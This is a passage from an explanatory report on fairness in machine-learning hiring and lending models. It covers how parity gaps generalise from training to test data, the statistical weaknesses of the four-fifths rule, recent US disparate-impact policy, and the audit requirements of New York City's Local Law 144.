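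On Adult, the difference penalty gave a better trade-off between parity and predictive performance in training, but Fair Mixup gave a better one on test data, as one would expect if the simpler penalty overfits. The result held on average over ten retrainings, and Fair Mixup also did best on demographic parity in celebrity photographs and online comments. It still did best on Adult when Chuang and Mroueh averaged the gap in decisions over nine cut-offs, so it had done more than equalise the mean scores.

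Chuang and Mroueh used balanced batches, with 500 people from each group. Their difference penalty still did worse on test data than Fair Mixup, so balancing the batches had not removed the generalisation problem.

Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2024), in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All*, later tested versions of Fair Mixup on 80 prediction tasks from US census surveys, with up to 81 groups at a time. Fair Mixup did worse than an ordinary network in nearly every experiment. When they tested its components separately, training on blended records improved results, while balanced batches and the fairness penalty made them worse.

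Halevy and colleagues measured multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match actual outcomes within each of many groups, so their result does not overturn the earlier finding. When two groups have different base rates, a model with equal average predictions must be wrong on average about at least one of them. A method that succeeds at demographic parity can therefore be expected to do badly on multicalibration. The study still shows that the benefits of Fair Mixup do not extend to fairness in general, and that the method, which was designed for two groups, works poorly with many.

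Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence on training and test gaps in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*. They predicted whether people in Oklahoma earned more than $50,000, using 14,333 people for training and 1,792 for testing. They constrained the difference between the losses of white and non-white people, but also reported a parity measure that equals half the usual gap. The figures below are doubled for comparison with the rest.

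| Method | Training gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.190 | 0.196 |
| Penalty on the difference in accuracy | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.164 | 0.172 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.166 | 0.116 |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.148 | 0.166 |
| Switching subgradient | 0.192 | 0.206 |

The last four methods are different algorithms for training under a constraint. The largest increase in the gap from training to test was 0.018, and one gap fell by 0.050. Test gaps ranged from 0.116 to 0.206 across methods, so with over 14,000 training examples, overfitting mattered less than the choice of method. A second task compared five groups by marital status in Virginia. A network with a penalty met its limits on loss differences for every group in training but exceeded the limit for divorced people on test data. The constrained algorithms stayed within the limits.

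### Splits and seeds

A single training run can give a misleading parity gap. Han and colleagues trained networks without a fairness penalty ten times on each data set, with a different split and seed each time. The table gives means and standard deviations in percentage points, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The last row is for census survey data from a later period than Adult.

| Data set | People | Accuracy | Parity gap |
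|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 75.4 ± 2.0 | 7.4 ± 4.4 |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 67.1 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 2.5 |
| Adult | 45,222 | 85.4 ± 0.3 | 16.7 ± 0.7 |
| Census income | 195,665 | 82.3 ± 0.1 | 9.1 ± 0.3 |

The parity gap varied two to three times as much as accuracy in every row. On German Credit, the standard deviation of the gap was more than half its mean. Han and colleagues advise against using that data set to assess fairness methods.

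Most of this variation could come from which people are in the test set. Accuracy is averaged over the whole test set, but the precision of the gap depends mainly on the size of the smaller group. If a fifth of COMPAS is held out, the test set has 1,234 people, of whom about 235 are women. Even with a fixed model, random splits would then change the gap by about 3.2 points and accuracy by about 1.2 points. Both figures are slightly above the observed ones, so there is no clear sign that the seed adds variation.

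To measure the seed's effect, a researcher has to keep the same people in the training and test sets and change only the random numbers. Yao and colleagues cite Friedler and others (2019) and Ganesh and others (2023) as evidence that fairness methods give unstable results. Han and colleagues likewise found that the gap fluctuated more than accuracy during training, on both tabular and image data. Methods that train a second network to guess people's groups from the predictions were especially hard to control. Han and colleagues got more stable gaps by stopping training only once the training steps had become very small.

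This variation makes it easy to report a gap that is too small. With a mean of 13.4 points and a standard deviation of 2.5, the smallest of ten gaps on COMPAS will typically be about 9.6 points. A developer who trains ten versions and publishes the test result of the one with the smallest gap will seem to have removed more than a quarter of the gap without doing anything to reduce it. Averaging over runs helps, but an average of five runs, the number Bastian and colleagues used, still has a standard error of about 1.1 points at this level of variation.

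### When the population changes

These experiments split the data at random, so the training and test sets come from the same population and the results reflect only sampling error and overfitting. When a bank trains a model in one state and uses it in another, the population also changes, and collecting more data from the first state will not solve that problem.

Suppose a model approves 60% of homeowners and 20% of renters, regardless of group. In the first state, half of each group own their homes, so the model approves 40% of both groups. In the second state, 70% of one group and 40% of the other are homeowners, so the approval rates are 48% and 36%, a gap of 0.12. The model's parity in the first state was real and not a result of overfitting, so even a training sample of a million people from that state would not have revealed the gap.

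In 2021, Ding, Hardt and others released a collection of prediction tasks that lets researchers compare models across states and years. The data come from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million US households every year. Kliachkin and colleagues took their Oklahoma and Virginia tasks from this collection, and Halevy and colleagues used it to build 80 tasks, one for each combination of the ten most populous states, four survey years and two outcomes. Training and testing separately in each state, as in the Oklahoma task, shows whether a method works in different populations. Researchers have to train a model in one state and test it in another to find out whether that model keeps its demographic parity elsewhere.

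That experiment needs two test sets. For example, a model might have a gap of 0.02 in training, 0.05 among held-out people from the same state and 0.17 in another state. If both test sets are large, 0.03 of the increase comes from overfitting and the other 0.12 from the change of population. With only the second test set, a researcher might attribute the whole increase of 0.15 to overfitting and try to fix it with more data from the original state.

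A bank in this position needs data from the new state, and it can use data on local applicants to reset its cut-offs with the method of Denis and colleagues.

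## Audits of systems in use

An auditor of a hiring or lending model usually sees the model's decisions about people but not its training data, so the auditor can estimate how unequal the decisions are but often can't tell whether overfitting is the cause. American audits mostly report a ratio of selection rates, the measure that employment regulators have used since 1978. In small groups this ratio is so imprecise that an employer who treats two groups alike can fall below the regulators' threshold more than half the time.

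### The four-fifths rule

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, adopted the four-fifths rule with three other agencies as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the rule, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and a rate above four fifths generally does not (EEOC, 2024).

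The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by 60% gives impact ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. The four-fifths rule therefore indicates adverse impact only for American Indians, whose ratio is below 0.80.

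In this example, the hiring rate for Hispanic applicants passes even though it is 12 percentage points below the rate for white applicants, so passing does not imply demographic parity. The gap allowed under the rule also depends on how selective the employer is. Another group's rate can be 2 points lower if the highest rate is 10%, and 18 points lower if the highest rate is 90%. An employer who accepts 98% of one group and 80% of another passes with a ratio of 0.82, but rejects the second group at ten times the rate of the first.

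The 1979 answers describe the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb, "not intended as a legal definition", meant to direct the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies. An employer who fails may keep the selection procedure by validating it, for instance by showing that test scores predict job performance. Smaller differences can also count against an employer who passes, if they are significant in both statistical and practical terms. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio is 0.90, which passes, but the difference is about seven standard errors.

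The agencies normally begin with the whole selection process. If a model that screens applications passes 50% of men and 30% of women, but later interviews make the final hiring rates equal, the agencies would not usually examine the model separately. A court might, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that an equal final result does not defeat a claim about one step in the process.

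### Ratios in small groups

Suppose 100 people from one group and 20 from another apply for jobs, and everyone has a 30% chance of selection. The chance of an impact ratio below 0.8, in either direction, is 53.4% by an exact binomial calculation and about 55% by a normal approximation. The 53.4% is made up of a 29.2% chance that the smaller group has the low rate and a 24.2% chance that the larger group does.

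One decision can change the result. If the employer selects 30 of the 100, the ratio is 0.83 if it selects five of the 20 and 0.67 if it selects four.

Adding people to the larger group hardly helps, as the following figures show.

| Applicants in each group | Chance of a ratio below 0.8 when both true rates are 30% |
|---|---|
| 100 and 20 | 53% |
| 1,000 and 20 | 50% |
| 500 and 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 and 200 | 6% |

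The four-fifths rule also misses real differences. If the larger group has 100 applicants and a true rate of 30%, and the smaller group has 20 applicants and a true rate of 21%, the true ratio is 0.7. The smaller group's observed rate will still reach four fifths of the larger group's about 38% of the time. A ratio below four fifths is only about twice as likely in this case as when the true rates are equal (62% against 29%), so it is weak evidence of a real difference.

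Under the guidelines, a ratio below four fifths may not constitute adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results over a longer period, or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. Pooling five years of applicants at the same rate would give groups of 500 and 100 and reduce the chance of a false alarm from 53% to 18%. But the employer may have replaced or retrained the model several times in those five years, and the pooled ratio would then not measure any single version.

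The 1979 answers fit poorly with this allowance. They say the agencies will normally apply the four-fifths threshold without calculating statistical significance, unless an employer makes many selections. But significance matters most in small samples, where a low ratio may well be due to chance.

### Federal enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The four-fifths rule belongs to disparate impact law, under which an employer can be liable for a practice with unequal effects even if it did not intend to discriminate. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (May 2023) discusses how to assess adverse impact in selection tools that use AI. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.

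An executive order of April 2025 directed all federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). The EEOC stopped investigating disparate-impact cases. The National Law Review reported that Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee, objected and pointed to the growing use of AI tools in employment decisions.

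The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race, and it read disparate impact as only a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. On this reading, a person who sues must show that a specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it. The employer needs to show only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The Justice Department gave aptitude tests, criminal background checks and SAT scores as examples of what employers may use on this basis.

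The opinion still allows statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. But it treats responding to an unequal result as a legal risk in itself, citing *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), where the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others. In 1991, Congress had already banned separate cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. An American employer therefore cannot simply repair a failed audit with the group-specific cut-offs that Denis and colleagues proposed.

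Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Justice Department rescinded parts of its own rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025. The Education Department did much the same for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases that August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

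None of this repealed Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel described the guidelines as still in effect. In an interview about the opinion with SHRM, an association of personnel managers, the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick said that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. The EEOC intends to withdraw its part of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's published plan projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and would not bind other agencies. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission had gone to the White House for review. There was no news of a final rule by early December.

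The EEOC (2026) also proposed in July to end the reports in which employers list their workforce by sex and race. Auditors would lose little, because calculating selection rates requires data on applicants, including those the employer rejected.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires audits regardless of federal policy. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use certain automated tools to screen candidates for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined each tool within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

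The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and each of the 14 combinations, such as Asian women. The federal guidelines compare men with women and racial groups with one another, but do not require comparisons between combinations. A tool could therefore pass the federal rule while rejecting most Black women, as in the "subset targeting" that Dwork and colleagues warned about.

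If the tool outputs a score, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. That median may be far from the employer's real cut-off. Suppose two groups have normally distributed scores with the same mean, but one group's standard deviation is half the other's. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only people who score at least one of the wider group's standard deviations above the mean, it interviews 15.9% of that group and 2.3% of the other, which gives an impact ratio of 0.14.

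An auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must justify the exclusion and report the category's size and selection or scoring rate. The 1979 federal answers use a similar 2% threshold. A category's share of the data is a poor guide to how precisely its rate is estimated. In an audit of 1,000 people, the auditor must include the ratio for a category of 20, although a 30% selection rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, but in an audit of 100,000 the auditor may leave out a category of 1,500, for which the standard error would be only 1.2 points.

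A published summary lists the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, the selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know. It does not have to include confidence intervals or significance tests, but a reader can calculate them from the counts. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to stop using a tool with a low one.

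Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. The missing reports don't prove violations, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether their tools do. An employer with a low ratio has a reason to decide that the law does not apply, or to stop using the tool. The published ratios are therefore probably higher than those of automated hiring tools in general.

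In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### From past applicants to future ones

An audit of every past applicant measures the gap among those people exactly, but it can only estimate long-run rates or the gap among next year's applicants, because for those purposes the past applicants are a sample.

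That estimate can be good if the employer finalised the model before the applicants arrived, because their records then work like held-out data. However, if a vendor later adds those records to the training data and releases a new version, it can't rely on the old audit or use the same records for an unbiased test of the new version. Applicants may also change from year to year, so even a perfect audit of last year's applicants can give a wrong estimate for this year's.

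Local Law 144 allows an auditor to combine data from several employers who use the same tool. An employer that contributed its own data or has never used the tool before may rely on such an audit. Combining data makes the groups larger, but it can hide or reverse a disparity.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective employer | 80 of 400 (20%) | 12 of 100 (12%) | 0.60 |
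| Less selective employer | 75 of 100 (75%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.60 |
| Combined | 155 of 500 (31%) | 192 of 500 (38%) | 1.24 |

Each of the two employers selects women at 60% of the men's rate. In the combined data women seem to do better than men, because most women applied to the employer that accepts a larger share of its applicants. The combined figures satisfy the four-fifths rule, since the men's rate is 81% of the women's. Women who apply to either employer next year will still be selected at 60% of the men's rate.

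When an employer has too little historical data, the auditor may use test data, such as records from another source, and must explain where the data came from. The result shows how the tool treats the people in those records. Its accuracy in predicting the gap among real applicants depends on how closely those people resemble the applicants, which the impact ratio does not measure.

### Many groups at once

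The upward bias in a sample gap grows when an auditor compares more groups. Suppose 1,400 people apply and each has a 30% chance of selection. If the auditor divides them into two equal groups, the lower selection rate is typically about 94% of the higher. With 14 groups of 100, the lowest rate is typically only about 59% of the highest, even though everyone still has the same 30% chance.

Lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel complained that "virtually every employment practice has at least some adverse impact" on some protected group. In samples of this size, nearly every practice would show such an impact by chance alone.

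In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower studied several single-number summaries of disparity, including the variance of the groups' results and the largest deviation from their average. They simulated data with different numbers of groups but the same total number of people, and averaged 1,000 simulations for each setting. Every measure they considered was too high on average. This happens with the variance because each observed rate is the true rate plus a sampling error, and the errors spread the observed rates further apart than the true ones.

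Slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) describe two practical consequences. A developer may change a model unnecessarily to reduce a disparity that is partly noise, which may reduce accuracy for everyone. Comparisons between different ways of grouping people are also unfair, because each grouping may have a different amount of bias.

The correction for the variance subtracts the average squared standard error of the groups' rates:

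corrected variance = max(0, observed variance − (1/K) × Σ SE_k²),

where K is the number of groups and SE_k is the standard error for group k. The method comes from meta-analysis, where Cochran used it in 1954 to separate real differences between studies from sampling error.

For example, four groups with selection rates of 20%, 28%, 32% and 40% have an observed variance of 69 squared percentage points, or a standard deviation of 8.3 points. With 100 people in each group, the average squared standard error is about 21, and the corrected standard deviation is 7.0 points. With 25 people in each group, the average squared standard error is 85, more than the observed variance, so the corrected value is zero. The auditor then has no evidence of differences beyond chance, but can't conclude that the underlying rates are equal.

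Without the floor at zero, the corrected variance is right on average if the estimates of the squared standard errors are too. The floor brings back some upward bias because it raises negative estimates to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The correction applies only to the variance, so it does not fix the impact ratios that New York requires. For those, the auditor divides every rate by the highest one, which is likely to be high partly by luck.

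### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval shows how precise a single estimated ratio is. The following intervals for the same impact ratio use a standard approximation based on its logarithm.

| Selected from each group | Impact ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 and 4 of 20 | 0.67 | 0.26 to 1.68 |
| 300 of 1,000 and 40 of 200 | 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.89 |
| 3,000 of 10,000 and 400 of 2,000 | 0.67 | 0.61 to 0.73 |

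The smallest audit is compatible with either a severe disadvantage or a large advantage for the second group. The middle one is good evidence that the true rates differ, but only the largest also establishes whether the true ratio is below 0.8.

Separate confidence intervals are not enough when an audit covers many groups. If an auditor calculates 14 independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true value is about 51%. An auditor who picks out the worst-looking group is especially likely to pick one whose interval misses. A union bound corrects for this by dividing the 5% by 14, which makes the margin for each group about 1.5 times as wide.

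Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a method that accounts for overlap between groups. For instance, the group of all women includes Black women, so chance errors in the two groups' rates tend to go in the same direction, which makes a union bound wider than necessary. The method uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the audit data with replacement, to estimate how large the errors are likely to be across all groups together. When the sample is large, the resulting bounds hold for every group at once at the chosen confidence level.

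An auditor can use these bounds to flag groups that a model treats worse than a chosen tolerance, or to certify that it treats a group acceptably. A group of 20 people will often be neither flagged nor certified. The method can cover infinitely many groups, such as every possible range of ages, if the collection of groups is not too complex. The auditor needs only the model's outputs for people outside the training data, not access to its internal workings.

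### The missing training gap

Suppose two vendors sell hiring models, and both models have a demographic parity gap of 0.06 in a very large audit. The first model also had a gap of 0.06 in training. The second had none in training, so its parity did not carry over to new people. More training data might help the second vendor but would probably do little for the first. An auditor who sees only applicants' data and the model's decisions can't distinguish the two cases, because doing so requires knowing the training gap.

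A regulator who only wants to know the gap in use does not need the training gap, but the auditor needs to know who was in the training data. The bank that accepted all of its training applicants had a gap of 0.50 among new people. If half of each group in an audit came from the training data, the measured gap would be 0.25. New York's rules do not require audits to exclude such people.

Even if the vendor discloses its training gap, a small audit may be inconclusive. With groups of 100 and 20 and a long-run selection rate of 30% in both, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.09, which is easy to mistake for overfitting.
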